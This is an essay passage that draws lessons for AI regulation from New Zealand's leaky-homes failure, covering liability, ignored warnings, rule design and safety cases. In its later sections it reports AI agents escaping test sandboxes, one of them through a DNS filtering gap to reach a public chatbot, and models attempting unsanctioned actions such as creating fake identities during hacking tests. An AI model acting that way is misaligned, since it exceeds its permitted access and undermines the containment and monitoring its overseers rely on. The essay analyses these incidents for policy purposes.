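A chain of AI suppliers could easily lead to arguments like those over New Zealand's apartment blocks. One company trains a model, another adapts it, a third builds an agent with it and a fourth uses the agent on its customers. If the agent causes harm, each can blame the others. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect full damages from the richest company, probably the developer, which might then check its customers more carefully or refuse the risky ones. Under proportionate liability, the victim could not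 recover the share owed by a small company that had gone out of business, but the developer would not pay for misuse that it could do little to prevent. New Zealand's experience favours joint and several liability where small companies can easily disappear, as many AI start-ups can.

Even the largest developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. A company with $50 billion in assets that caused $1 trillion in damage could pay only 5 per cent of it, so the threat of liability would be far too weak a deterrent. American nuclear law has addressed this problem since 1957. Reactor operators must carry private insurance, and if an accident is too large for one operator's policy, all of them must contribute to a shared pool. The pool gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. However, the law also caps the industry's total liability, so the public may pay for damage above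 the cap.

Insurers have so far moved in the other direction. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude some AI claims from their business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Specialist firms still sell cover for narrower risks, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information.

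The insurers' caution is reasonable. Thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so a single hidden defect could produce thousands of claims at once, just as a flaw in a popular house design could for a home warranty provider. An insurer could limit how many of its customers used one model, as the warranty provider could limit its exposure to one kind of wall. To set a sensible price, it would also need to know how likely the defect was. There are no past claims for a planted trigger or an undiscovered ability, so the insurer would have to get evidence from inside the developer before it wrote the policy.

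## Warnings that regulators received and did not act on

Evidence from inside a building or a company helps only if whoever receives it acts on it. From 1998, New Zealand's Building Industry Authority (BIA) received letters, photographs and samples of rotten framing, but the BIA took four years to tell the minister.

### The warnings in order

The first warning came in October 1994, when Greg O'Sullivan, a director of the surveying firm Prendos, told the New Zealand Herald that leaks and rot in new stucco houses were "a potential time bomb". Within days the president of the Auckland Master Builders Association supported him. In 1996 the cladding manufacturer Hitex sent the BIA a 66-page booklet on problems with the methods and materials used in stucco walls, according to NZ Herald's *The untreated timber debate*.

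Greg's brother Philip, also at Prendos, then began writing to the regulator. He gives his account in a statement on the news site Scoop, *BIA's Involvement In The Leaky Building Issue* (2002). In March 1998 he asked the BIA and others for help identifying decay and repairing rotten buildings, and in April he invited them to Auckland to see the problem. They did not respond. In October he proposed a study of the reports Prendos had written for house buyers, and offered to work on it over Christmas. Bill Porteous, the BIA's chief executive, liked the idea but told him to find an academic institution to do it. The BIA sponsored the study, which came out in May 2001.

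In December 1998 O'Sullivan sent a six-page report on dry rot in houses with monolithic cladding. Laxon found its list of causes almost identical to the one the official inquiry produced four years later, including the loss of eaves, complicated architecture and too much subcontracting. O'Sullivan says he got no reply.

More people warned regulators in 1999. In September John Kinnonmonth, who had chaired the committee behind the 1995 timber standard, asked them to reconsider the decision to allow untreated framing, and wrote that it was not enough to blame bad building. In October Greg O'Sullivan warned that rotting balconies could cause another Cave Creek, where a viewing platform collapsed in 1995 and killed 14 people. In November his brother sent photographs of a dangerously rotten balcony.

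In February 2000 Mick Hedley, a scientist at the Forest Research institute, found that rot spread extensively through untreated pine but did not affect pine treated with boron. The BIA held a one-day meeting on timber later that year. That November Philip O'Sullivan sent another report, recommending treated timber and a drainage gap behind the cladding. Claire Benge, a technical adviser at the BIA, called the gap "an unjustifiable increase in cost to the industry". She told him she had discussed his paper only with colleagues and had not formally presented it to the authority's members.

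According to the chairman, Barry Brown, the members first heard of the problem in August 2001. They then decided to commission the inquiry, and Brown wrote to the minister, George Hawkins, on 30 April 2002. The BIA warned the public about balconies in August 2002, 33 months after it received the photographs.

Much of this chronology depends on the O'Sullivans and on journalists who interviewed them. The Building Industry Authority (BIA) did not deny receiving the O'Sullivans' warnings, but the timeline attached to its *BIA strongly rejects reported allegations* (2002) starts only in April 2001.

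### What the regulator said in its defence

The BIA argued that the evidence had been anecdotal. Prendos had alerted it to just two problem houses in 2001, when builders were putting up more than 25,000 a year, and no council had confirmed a wider problem. It said that raising the alarm on such limited evidence would have been irresponsible and destroyed the value of many people's homes. Porteous added that the BIA could not act on a single rotting balcony because individual buildings were the councils' responsibility. According to the journalist Francesca Mold, he told MPs that the authority was a "toothless tiger" in dealing with councils. He also argued that the houses had decayed "because of non-compliance with the building code", so the fault lay with whoever had broken the Code.

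Porteous also claimed some credit because the BIA eventually took the risk of commissioning an independent inquiry. That is true, and the inquiry's frank report did the BIA a good deal of damage.

The complaint about anecdotes was partly fair. People usually call a surveyor when they already suspect a fault, so Prendos's letters could not show what share of new houses leaked. Prendos also earned money from surveys and repairs. But the BIA's comparison of two bad houses to 25,000 would be reassuring only if somebody had examined all 25,000, and it left out everything Prendos had sent between 1998 and 2000.

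The councils' silence was weak evidence that there was no widespread problem. Councils saw houses during construction, not five years later when the frames had rotted, and a council that reported its own mistakes risked being sued. If the Building Industry Authority had thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a widespread problem, and a 20 per cent chance that councils would report it if it existed, their silence should have lowered its estimate only to about 44 per cent.

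The BIA later won in court on the question of who was responsible. In 2012 a majority of the Supreme Court of New Zealand noted that the draft law had given the BIA a general duty to monitor councils, but the Bill introduced into Parliament had replaced it with a narrower power to review them. Councils were legally required to gather the information they needed. The BIA had 13 staff for more than 70 councils, and the minister set its levy, which had fallen in 1994.

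Chief Justice Sian Elias disagreed. She noted that the Act also required the BIA to advise the minister, spread information about building control and generally take whatever steps were necessary or desirable to achieve the law's purposes. The judges were deciding whether the BIA had to pay damages to a council, a narrower question than whether it should have acted. The council had never argued that the BIA had a separate duty in 1998 to warn it, and the majority held that it was too late for the council to add that claim.

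O'Sullivan was asking the BIA for a coordinated response and tighter rules on cladding, not for repairs to a balcony. Councils could not rewrite the national documents, but the BIA could, as it did when it changed its acceptable solution to require treated framing again from April 2004.

### A rule that cannot fail

The BIA was correct that leaking houses broke the Code, because under the Code walls must not let in water that could cause undue dampness. But if every leak is blamed on the builder, no number of leaks can show a fault in the Code, and the BIA could have given the same answer about one leaking house or 42,000.

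The same reasoning applied to the 18 per cent moisture limit for untreated framing. According to the NZ Herald, the BIA treated any timber above the limit as a construction defect, so wet timber could not count as evidence that the standard was unrealistic.

A prescriptive rule is easier to prove wrong than an outcome-based one. If a builder follows an official drawing of how to seal a joint and the joint leaks, the drawing is at fault. Testing an outcome-based rule means finding out whether competent people who try to follow it usually succeed, and whether the checkers catch those who do not. O'Sullivan had offered the BIA a small test of this kind in his November 2000 report, which described his own house. The house was well built and had monolithic cladding, and it leaked. It had not rotted, because its frame was treated.

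When the inquiry published its final section in November 2002, Porteous conceded that "certain inadequacies" in the Code and its acceptable solutions had contributed to the problem, the NZ Herald reported.

An AI regulator could use the same defence. If a law required a model's remaining risk to be "acceptable" and the model then caused a disaster, officials could say that the developer had broken the law and that the law was sound. They could avoid this by publishing in advance what would count as evidence that the rule was not working, such as a certain number of serious incidents among models that had passed.

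### Why the warnings led nowhere

The warnings went unheeded partly because nobody had the duty to count cases of rot. Each council was responsible for its own district, and the BIA reviewed only a few councils at a time. In its 1995 review of North Shore City Council, the BIA noted that inspectors were working in half-hour slots and recommended a close watch on whether they had time to be thorough. It did not review that council again until 2001, when its report was similar. A third review in 2003, after the scandal, was highly critical. The reviewers saw the weaknesses more clearly once they knew what to look for, and an official adding up reports of rot from several cities could have told them sooner.

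The burden of proof was also on the person giving the warning. Brown said he wrote to the minister as soon as he had "firm (and not merely anecdotal) information". The BIA sponsored the study published in May 2001, but it had left O'Sullivan to find the researchers, and by his account it played down the results. The BIA had demanded much less evidence when it accepted untreated timber, without requiring anyone to show that the timber would stay dry behind a plastered wall.

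Finally, acting would have required the BIA to admit a mistake. It had approved untreated framing as an acceptable solution in February 1998, only weeks before O'Sullivan's first letter. Reversing that decision would have embarrassed it and might have helped people who wanted to sue. This motive is inferred from the timing, since nobody at the BIA gave it as a reason. According to the NZ Herald, Porteous described a different fear, that raising the alarm over a false problem would make the BIA look "silly". Others in the industry had clearer reasons to keep quiet. The journalist Catherine Masters reported that O'Sullivan told MPs that fear of litigation had "log-jammed" the industry and that only the regulator was free to act.

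These causes need different remedies. Parliament could fix the lack of counting by funding one office to do it. The burden of proof would be fairer if a regulator needed less evidence to investigate a danger than to ban a product. Fear of admitting fault is harder to remove, and the usual answer is to have a separate body investigate. In the United States, for example, the agency that investigates air accidents is separate from the one that writes the aviation rules.

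### What a cheap check could have found

Porteous complained that his critics were speaking in hindsight, and regulators do receive many warnings that come to nothing. Nobody has published a count of the warnings the BIA received, so the figures in this example are invented. If the BIA received 50 serious-sounding warnings a year and one was right, it could not have fully investigated them all. Spending five working days on each would have taken 250 days, slightly more than one of its 13 employees would work in a year. If those five days were enough to dismiss nine out of ten false alarms, about six warnings a year would remain for closer study, including the real one.

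The BIA could have started by visiting Auckland. O'Sullivan says the inquiry's members spent just two hours with him in 2002, looking at two houses under repair, and told him it had changed their whole perception of the issue. The next step could have been the study he proposed in October 1998. The inspection reports already existed, so the BIA might have had results in early 1999 instead of May 2001. Between those dates, builders were putting up about 9,000 homes with monolithic cladding every year.

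Prendos's customers were not typical, so the BIA could then have examined 30 recently certified plaster-clad homes chosen at random. If only 5 per cent of such homes had leaked, the chance of finding six or more leaky ones among the 30 would have been below one in 200. If 40 per cent had leaked, the chance of finding fewer than six would have been below one in 100. A sample this small could therefore have distinguished leaks caused by a few careless builders from a national problem. Moisture meters would have missed some leaks, and owners would have had to agree to the inspections. The BIA could have avoided the public alarm it feared by keeping the addresses private.

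The BIA should be judged by the evidence available at each date. In 1995 hardly anyone foresaw how badly the new timber would turn out, as even the harshest industry critics admitted to Laxon. By the end of 1998 the BIA had good reason to investigate but not yet to ban anything. By November 1999 it had photographs of a balcony that could kill someone, and a public warning would have cost little. By mid-2000, when Hedley had published his tests, it had enough evidence to suspend its approval of untreated timber behind monolithic cladding. By this standard, the BIA's worst failure was to say nothing about the balconies.

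### Signs that a regulator could watch for

Five things were visible in New Zealand by 2000 without opening a single wall.

| Sign | New Zealand by 2000 |
|---|---|
| New designs spread faster than checks on them | Monolithic cladding had gone from under 10 per cent of houses in the 1970s and 1980s to about 40 per cent, and councils rarely inspected walls just before the cladding went on |
| Approvals depend on makers' documents | Councils accepted appraisals and producer statements, often without asking more |
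| Several sources report the same fault | Surveyors, a cladding maker, the timber committee's chairman and a government scientist had all raised concerns |
| The same failure has happened abroad | The BIA had a full report on Canada's leaking buildings by July 1998 |
| Disputes end in secret | Owners and builders settled most cases out of court, many of them confidentially |

None of these signs proves that a product is dangerous. Many successful products spread quickly, and their approvals often depend on the maker's own tests. A regulator can use the signs to decide where to spend those five days. The third sign deserves the most weight, though the New Zealand sources were not wholly independent, since Hedley began his tests after hearing of O'Sullivan's findings.

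The first sign is partly present in AI in late 2026. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased model, called Model 2, that its staff used "heavily" along with Mythos 5 for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outside testers mostly see models that a developer intends to release, so a company may come to depend on a model that few outsiders have examined. But developers have also slowed down for checks. OpenAI delayed its Astra model that same month because the company could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

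Reliance on makers' documents is easier to find. Anthropic's August report on Model 2 ran to 186 pages. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that the company said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Anthropic therefore supplied the evidence, the safeguards and the conclusion. A cladding appraisal at least came from someone other than the manufacturer. But AI developers face more outside tests after release than New Zealand's cladding makers did.

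The clearest of the five signs is that several sources report the same fault. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that models had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

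Anthropic then searched its records of more than 141,000 hacking evaluations and found three escapes, or about one in 47,000, according to the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again"). Badly configured network barriers at an outside testing partner had made the escapes possible. The two companies whose systems the models reached had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so silence from possible victims is weak reassurance, as silence from New Zealand's councils was.

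Foreign precedents matter less for AI because developers usually release a model in many countries at about the same time, so no country can learn from another's mistakes first. The nearest equivalent is an incident at a rival company. Companies have begun to settle cases confidentially, including the one in January 2026 over the death of a teenager who used Character.AI. So far, though, the two largest developers have been more open about their models' sandbox escapes than New Zealand's builders were about rot.

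### Warnings from AI companies' own staff

The people best placed to give warnings like O'Sullivan's work for the AI developers. *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, February 2026) described a round of warnings and departures, and reported that OpenAI had dismantled a team meant to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Another person quoted there said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

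By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On 24 November Mills (2026) reported in Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been hard to contain in tests. Some of her sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back.

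Two dozen sources are a small, self-selected share of the staff at companies with thousands of employees, and safety staff differ in how much today's models alarm them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

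Motives are also hard to judge. An employee who owns shares in a developer may lose money by criticising it, which makes the warning more believable, but the claim that a model is too powerful to release can also work as advertising. The larger difference from New Zealand is that O'Sullivan named the joint, the timber and the type of rot, so anyone could check. Most public warnings from AI staff are too general to check this way, partly because employees cannot publish details of unreleased models.

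A regulator could check the warnings with little effort by asking both companies for their records of containment tests on the models in question, and by interviewing a random sample of the safety staff in private instead of waiting for volunteers. It would not have to decide in advance whether the warnings were right. But no official in the United States yet has a clear duty to do this, much as nobody in New Zealand had a duty to count leaking houses.

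### A signal that led to a pause

OpenAI acted quickly on a warning in September 2026. On 20 September, an AI agent in training was working on a search task and was supposed to use a stored, offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. A Chinese newspaper reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and other public services kept running.

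OpenAI acted because the incident contradicted its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nobody had been seriously harmed, and OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones. In it, OpenAI had relied on two assumptions: the model had no way to reach the live internet, and if it ever did get through, the company's monitors would notice. The monitoring worked, but one escape was enough to disprove the assumption about access, so nobody had to estimate how common such escapes were or show that they did damage. New Zealand's Code contained no claim that a single leaking house could have disproved.

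The other obstacles were also lower. OpenAI had people whose job was to watch for this event, so no outsider had to prove that it had happened. Admitting the fault was fairly easy, since the company had found it on its own systems and lifted the pause on 1 October.

The pause also led to lasting changes. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more safeguards, although the abandoned run had already penalised this kind of escape. In October it cut live internet access from the training of its frontier models, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed during the episode. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can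 stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

This kind of signal was easier to detect because a forbidden network connection leaves a record at once, while a hidden ability or a planted behaviour might trigger no alert. The agent escaped in September even though OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August as a precaution, following the July attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them. No law required it to stop or to satisfy an official before it started again.

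## Whether the outcome-based form was to blame, and what the alternatives offer

OpenAI decided when its September pause could end. A law could take that decision away from a developer by prescribing safeguards, requiring a plan, requiring evidence of safety or making release wait for an official's approval. The choice among these depends partly on why New Zealand's homes leaked. If the outcome-based form of the Building Code caused the leaks, lawmakers should avoid that form for AI, but if weak checking caused them, a different kind of rule with equally weak checking would probably fail too.

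### The case against the form

A critic of outcome-based rules could set out the case as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The rule states only the result, so people may choose any design.
2. Nobody can see at the time of approval whether a design will achieve the result.
3. Officials approve new designs faster than they can check them.
4. Builders repeat a bad design many times before anyone recognises the failure.
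5. Failures therefore accumulate while the records show compliance.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but the freedom to choose a design matters less than it seems. If a rule prescribed a bad wall in detail, officials would approve it quickly and builders would keep building it until the frames rotted. Freedom adds to the danger indirectly, because officials who must judge more designs by a vaguer standard fall behind more easily.

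Each premise is open to objection. New Zealand's Code came with official designs that any builder could use, so it did not state only the required result. A standards committee of the kind that wrote the old prescriptive rules made one of the costliest decisions, which was to permit untreated framing. Nobody had approved untreated frames, sealed cladding and missing eaves as a set, but a prescriptive code that lists acceptable parts one by one doesn't approve combinations either.

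When approving a house, an official could not tell from a drawing whether a wall would stay dry, but could see that the house had no eaves. Chown (2000), in *Scope, Content and Determination of the National Building Code of Canada*, told a Canadian inquiry that people had known for at least 150 years to use ordinary stucco only under overhanging roofs. The American architect A. J. Downing had made it his first rule of stuccoing. An official who knew this could have asked what made up for the missing eaves. This argument applies only to designs with a long history.

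Whether officials fall behind depends on fees, staff and their power to refuse, all of which a legislature can change without rewriting the rule. Inspectors have to look at flashings before the cladding goes on, whether the law requires flashings or only a dry wall. But under a prescriptive rule they know what to look for, so the same staff can check more houses. Defenders of an outcome-based rule therefore have to show that the government will pay for the extra checking, which New Zealand's government did not do.

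Builders repeated the fault for as long as they did partly because the Building Industry Authority (BIA) chose not to pursue warnings it had from 1998. But frames take years to rot, so even a regulator that acted on the first warning letter would have had about four years' worth of suspect houses to deal with. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that nobody examines a sample of approved houses afterwards, which a regulator could do under any kind of rule.

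### Leaks under other codes

Buildings also rotted in places that had not adopted New Zealand's Code. In Vancouver, repairs to leaking apartments built in the 1980s cost owners between C$600 million and C$1 billion, according to a commission of inquiry cited by Reevely, Osman and Smith in *Crumbling condos show the risk in Carney’s housebuilding plan*.

CMHC, Canada's national housing agency, compared 37 buildings that had needed at least C$10,000 in repairs with 9 that had stayed sound for five years or more. Its *Survey of Building Envelope Failures in the Coastal Climate of British Columbia* traced about 90 per cent of the problems to joints between parts of the wall, or to places where something such as a window passed through it. The sound buildings had larger roof overhangs, fewer complicated features, more flashings and less exposure to wind. Every type of cladding had failed somewhere.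 Vancouver's planners had counted roof overhangs towards the floor area a developer could build, which encouraged designers to leave them out, much as Auckland's planning limits did.

Chown, who advised the body that publishes Canada's building code, explained that the code combined prescriptive and outcome-based requirements. Vancouver's experience is therefore weaker evidence that the form of the rule hardly matters than it would be if the code had been purely prescriptive. From 1965 the code required larger buildings to have joints that resisted rain, and drainage wherever some water was likely to get in. From 1970 it also accepted any alternative that past performance, tests or evaluations showed to be suitable. The drainage requirement was more specific than New Zealand's clause on moisture, but Vancouver's builders still put up walls that relied on a sealed outer face.

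Canadian code-writers also failed to act on a warning. In 1987 Jim Currie, who ran British Columbia's building standards branch, wrote to them that tightly sealed walls might trap moisture. In 1992 their committee declined to recommend changes without "further documentation of problems with Code-conforming buildings". That condition is nearly impossible to meet if any building that lets in rain counts as violating the code. Chown defends the committee on the grounds that Currie was worried about damp air from indoors, whereas rain ruined the apartments. The committee was therefore right to doubt his explanation, but it missed a chance to investigate.

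In North Carolina, the leaking houses were built under the part of the state's code that most resembled New Zealand's. Kidder (1996), in The Virginian-Pilot, described houses covered in synthetic stucco, which is coated polystyrene with no drainage behind it. The code classed it as an "alternative" method that had to meet performance standards, and inspectors relied on the manufacturers' engineering reports and installation instructions.

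In 1995 Allen Golden, a county building official in Wilmington, tested 31 of these houses and found excessive moisture in all but two. Later tests found moisture problems in 98 per cent of 300 houses across the state. Most readings were below the level at which wood rots, and the manufacturers' association estimated that about half of the affected houses would cost less than $3,000 to repair.

Golden had raised his suspicions earlier that year, but most people had blamed poor installation or a faulty product. He kept testing until he could show that the problem affected houses of every price and many brands of cladding. The state set up a task force in September, and by February 1996 it had issued guidelines making individual inspectors responsible for judging the cladding. Golden considered this "technically impossible to do", so his county stopped accepting the product. The trade magazine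 Pro Builder later reported that North Carolina and Georgia had banned the undrained kind in their codes.

Six months from testing to refusal was much faster than New Zealand managed, but the full American delay was longer than that. *The Use of Synthetic Stucco in Virginia* (Virginia Board of Housing and Community Development, 1998) dates reports of trouble in several states to 1985 onwards. The damage may have stayed smaller partly because synthetic stucco covered only 3.2 per cent of American wood-framed houses. About 41 per cent of New Zealand's new homes had monolithic cladding, although that is a broader category and the figure excludes existing homes.

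Virginia's code for houses did not mention the cladding. The advisory committee behind the report recommended that wooden frames carry only types that could drain. This remedy was prescriptive but narrow, because builders could still choose any system that drained.

The political scientist Peter May considered both places in a 2003 article on New Zealand's leaky homes. Layton quotes his judgement that problems would have arisen under the old rules too, but "very likely would have been identified and addressed before becoming a crisis". New claddings did leak under other codes, which supports the first half of that judgement. It is less clear whether a prescriptive code catches leaks sooner, since both of these codes had performance requirements and British Columbia's troubles had lasted about ten years by 1998.

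### What the reviewers blamed

When the inquiry delivered its final section in November 2002, the BIA said in a press release carried by Scoop that the inquiry had found the Building Act "fundamentally sound". This was the BIA's own summary, and as the regulator it had an interest in that reading. According to Laxon's excerpts, the inquiry itself recommended telling the minister that features of the Act and Code were "deficient and have contributed to the weathertightness problem".

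The inquiry into the leaky homes found "ample evidence" that the freedom to innovate had brought real benefits, and the people it interviewed did not generally want to return to highly prescriptive controls. Its main objection was that the government administered the Building Act too lightly and relied too much on market forces.

Legislators had also left out a compulsory guarantee scheme for houses, which the commission behind the reform had proposed and called integral to the new system. New Zealand had closed a similar body, the Building Performance Guarantee Corporation, in 1987. The economist Brian Easton suggests that the corporation might have identified the leaks earlier if it had survived. His *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* (2010) argues that the Code's designers never properly asked what would happen if a house failed to meet the required result, an omission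 he calls the "Murphy gap", after Murphy's law. He also lists causes unrelated to the Code, including upheaval in local government and lay-offs that may have led under-qualified workers to become builders.

Peter Mumford, a government official, puts more weight on the change of regime. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010), he explains that under the old system, technology changed in small steps and people learned by trial and error. The 1991 Act allowed larger steps, but no new institution took over pooling what people learned. Councils and certifiers had to make judgements that technical committees had previously made. This account explains a lot, though it fits the timber decision badly, because a standards committee made that decision.

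Mumford (2011), in *Best Practice Regulation*, argues that the regime failed because a very large number of buildings leaked over many years, not merely because some did. He thinks reviewers in the mid-1990s would probably have approved of the regime's flexibility but worried about its lack of formal risk assessment, monitoring and expertise. He acknowledges the limitations of hindsight, and a reviewer who already knows which weaknesses mattered can easily find them.

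Zuccollo and Hensen argue that prescriptive and performance-based rules fail in different ways. A prescriptive rule fails when the assumptions behind it change or prove incomplete. The Christchurch earthquakes, for example, showed that houses could comply with a prescriptive code and still be at risk because the ground beneath them was poorly understood. A performance-based rule fails when testing cannot keep up with innovation, or when problems take too long to appear.

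*Weathertight Buildings and Performance-based Regulation*, a later chapter by Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley, sets four conditions for a workable performance-based rule. Regulators must define the goal, set the level required, have a way to measure the result, and be able to cope with catastrophic failure. New Zealand's clause on moisture met only the first. The outcome-based form was therefore a risk, but a government that met the other three conditions could have managed it.

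### Whether the reform paid for itself

Layton instead asks whether New Zealand ended up worse off than it would have been under the old rules. He starts from PwC's estimate of the repair bill and adjusts it step by step.

| Step | Cost (NZ$ billion) |
|---|---|
| PwC's estimate, in 2008 prices | 11.3 |
| Convert to 1991 prices, since residential building prices rose 102 per cent | 5.6 |
| Discount at 8 per cent a year, with repairs spread evenly over 1993 to 2020 | 1.9 |
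| Deduct 23 per cent for houses that would have leaked anyway | 1.46 |
| Deduct one-eighth for sales tax, which is a transfer to the government | 1.30 |
| Add 10 per cent for buildings other than homes | 1.43 |

Discounting makes the largest difference after inflation, because $100 spent on repairs in 2020 counts as only $9.94 in 1991. The 23 per cent deduction depends on May's judgement. Layton assumes that officials would have recognised the problem after three years under the old rules, so he deducts three of the roughly thirteen years of faulty building.

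Layton then compares the NZ$1.43 billion with the value of everything built from 1993 to 2005, NZ$77.44 billion in 1991 prices. If the new freedom raised the productivity of that work by more than about 1.8 per cent on average, the reform could have produced a net benefit. Zuccollo and Hensen restate this as 1.8 per cent "per annum", but Layton means an average over the whole period. A gain that grew by about a quarter of a percentage point each year would be enough.

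The threshold is too low, however, because Layton discounts the repairs but not the building work. Discounting both the same way, and assuming construction was spread evenly over the thirteen years, reduces the value of the building work to about NZ$40 billion and raises the required gain to 3.5 per cent. A lower discount rate raises the required gain further, since most of the repairs came after the building work. The next table repeats the calculation without rounding between steps, so Layton's 1.43 becomes 1.40.

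| Discount rate | Cost in 1991 (NZ$ billion) | Gain needed by Layton's method | Gain needed if both sides are discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.40 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 4% | 2.28 | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 0% | 4.15 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

The required gain also depends on the other assumptions. At 8 per cent, it rises from 3.5 to 4.5 per cent if the old rules would have prevented the leaks altogether. If PwC's expert panel was right that repairs would cost NZ$23 billion, it rises to about 7 per cent. If the old rules would have taken six years instead of three to expose the problem, it falls to about 2.4 per cent.

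Layton does not measure the actual gain, which he says is hard to quantify. Some of it may have come from the same changes that caused the rot. Untreated framing could save a builder up to about 3 per cent of the cost of an average house. It is legitimate to count that saving as a gain, because the repair bill is counted as a cost. But a committee could also have relaxed the timber standard under the old rules, in which case neither the saving nor much of the rot can be attributed to the 1991 reform.

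Layton's conclusion that a net benefit is "not inconceivable" still holds, but the reform needed about twice the gain he calculated. His calculation also leaves out illness and distress, and it does not show who paid. Builders and early buyers could benefit from the savings while later owners paid for the repairs.

Zuccollo and Hensen argue that even a law with a net benefit cannot last if it has no way of dealing with large losses that fall on a few people. New Zealand's government eventually offered to pay 25 per cent of owners' approved repair costs, with participating councils paying another 25 per cent, if the owners agreed not to sue either of them. The July text of the US FRONTIER Act would have required a similar weighing of benefits and harms for each AI model before those benefits and harms were known.

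### Tighter rules since 2004

Mumford describes the regime that replaced the 1991 Act as still performance-based but more conservative. Houses built under it have still leaked. BRANZ, the building research association, reported in August 2020 that several recent studies had found weathertightness problems in houses less than ten years old. For BRANZ's *Industry perceptions of weathertightness failure in residential construction*, researchers surveyed and interviewed people in the industry about the causes. Their answers pointed to "a systems failure within the industry", and many of the remedies they suggested concerned how builders and their suppliers work.

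The study records opinions rather than a leak rate, so it cannot show whether the 2004 reforms reduced the problem. They probably did, since drained cavities and treated frames make a leak less harmful. But leaks have persisted, which shows that better official drawings are not enough if people on site build the joints badly.

More prescription also has drawbacks. Zuccollo and Hensen warn that tighter rules can discourage investment in new methods and penalise firms that invested under the old rules.

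Prescriptive rules for AI would have the additional weakness that regulators have no stock of proven designs to draw on. According to Chown, many provisions in Canada's building code describe constructions that have worked over time, whether or not anyone knows exactly why. AI regulators can prescribe particular safeguards, such as cutting off live internet access during training, but they cannot prescribe a complete method for making a safe model.

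### Monitoring and limited trials

Mumford argues that regulators should treat a new regime as an experiment and keep checking how it works in practice. Zuccollo and colleagues want one central authority to be responsible for administering the building code, which would also give someone the job of collecting reports of failures.

British Columbia came closer to this in 1998, when it set up its Homeowner Protection Office. Officials told the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia (2003) that the office's programmes included builder licensing, compulsory private warranty insurance, research, and financial help for owners of leaky homes. The warranty covers the outer walls and roof for five years, compared with one year for non-structural defects under New Zealand's current bill.

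Monitoring cannot prevent the first failures, but a cap on how many houses use a new design can limit them. Zuccollo and Hensen discuss allowing 1,000 such houses and reviewing them until officials understand the risk. If 40 per cent of them leaked and each cost NZ$270,000 to deal with, the bill would be NZ$108 million, less than 1 per cent of PwC's total.

They doubt this would work for houses, because a trial has to last as long as the defect takes to appear. Officials would also have to decide who may join, what to compare the houses with and who pays if they fail. Staged releases of AI models are easier to run, though a short release would also miss defects that take a long time to appear.

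### Plans and safety cases

Management-based rules suit a risk that regulators cannot measure, because they require the firm to think through its own hazards. They fail when the firm writes the required plan without doing that thinking. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, American regulators had approved a response plan in which BP listed walruses among the wildlife of the Gulf of Mexico, where none live. The plan included the required section on wildlife, so checking that every section was present would not have caught the error.

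A safety case is more demanding than a plan because someone other than the company examines its argument and evidence. The engineer Judith Hackitt, who reviewed England's building rules after the Grenfell Tower fire, recommended a similar approach in *Building a Safer Future*. Clients, designers, contractors and owners would have to demonstrate that their buildings were safe, and a joint authority would hold them to account. After the disaster, she wanted a "truly outcomes-based" framework with much stronger checking.

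Safety cases have failed too. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the case as paperwork. A safety case therefore depends on having capable people try to disprove it.

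The most useful safety cases state assumptions that an event could disprove, as OpenAI's did about internet access before its September pause. A claim that the remaining risk is "acceptable" doesn't give as clear a reason to stop. Developers may therefore prefer vague claims, which a regulator would have to reject.

### Approval before release

New Zealand already required an official's approval for buildings, but the approvers could not recognise a bad wall. Requiring approval before an AI model's release may therefore be a weaker remedy than it looks. Approval also reassures people. Owners asked the inquiry how a nearly new building with a code compliance certificate could be leaking so badly. A certificate for an AI model could mislead its users in the same way.

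If officials take the checks seriously, approval can fail by delay instead, as in the queue model and at England's Building Safety Regulator.

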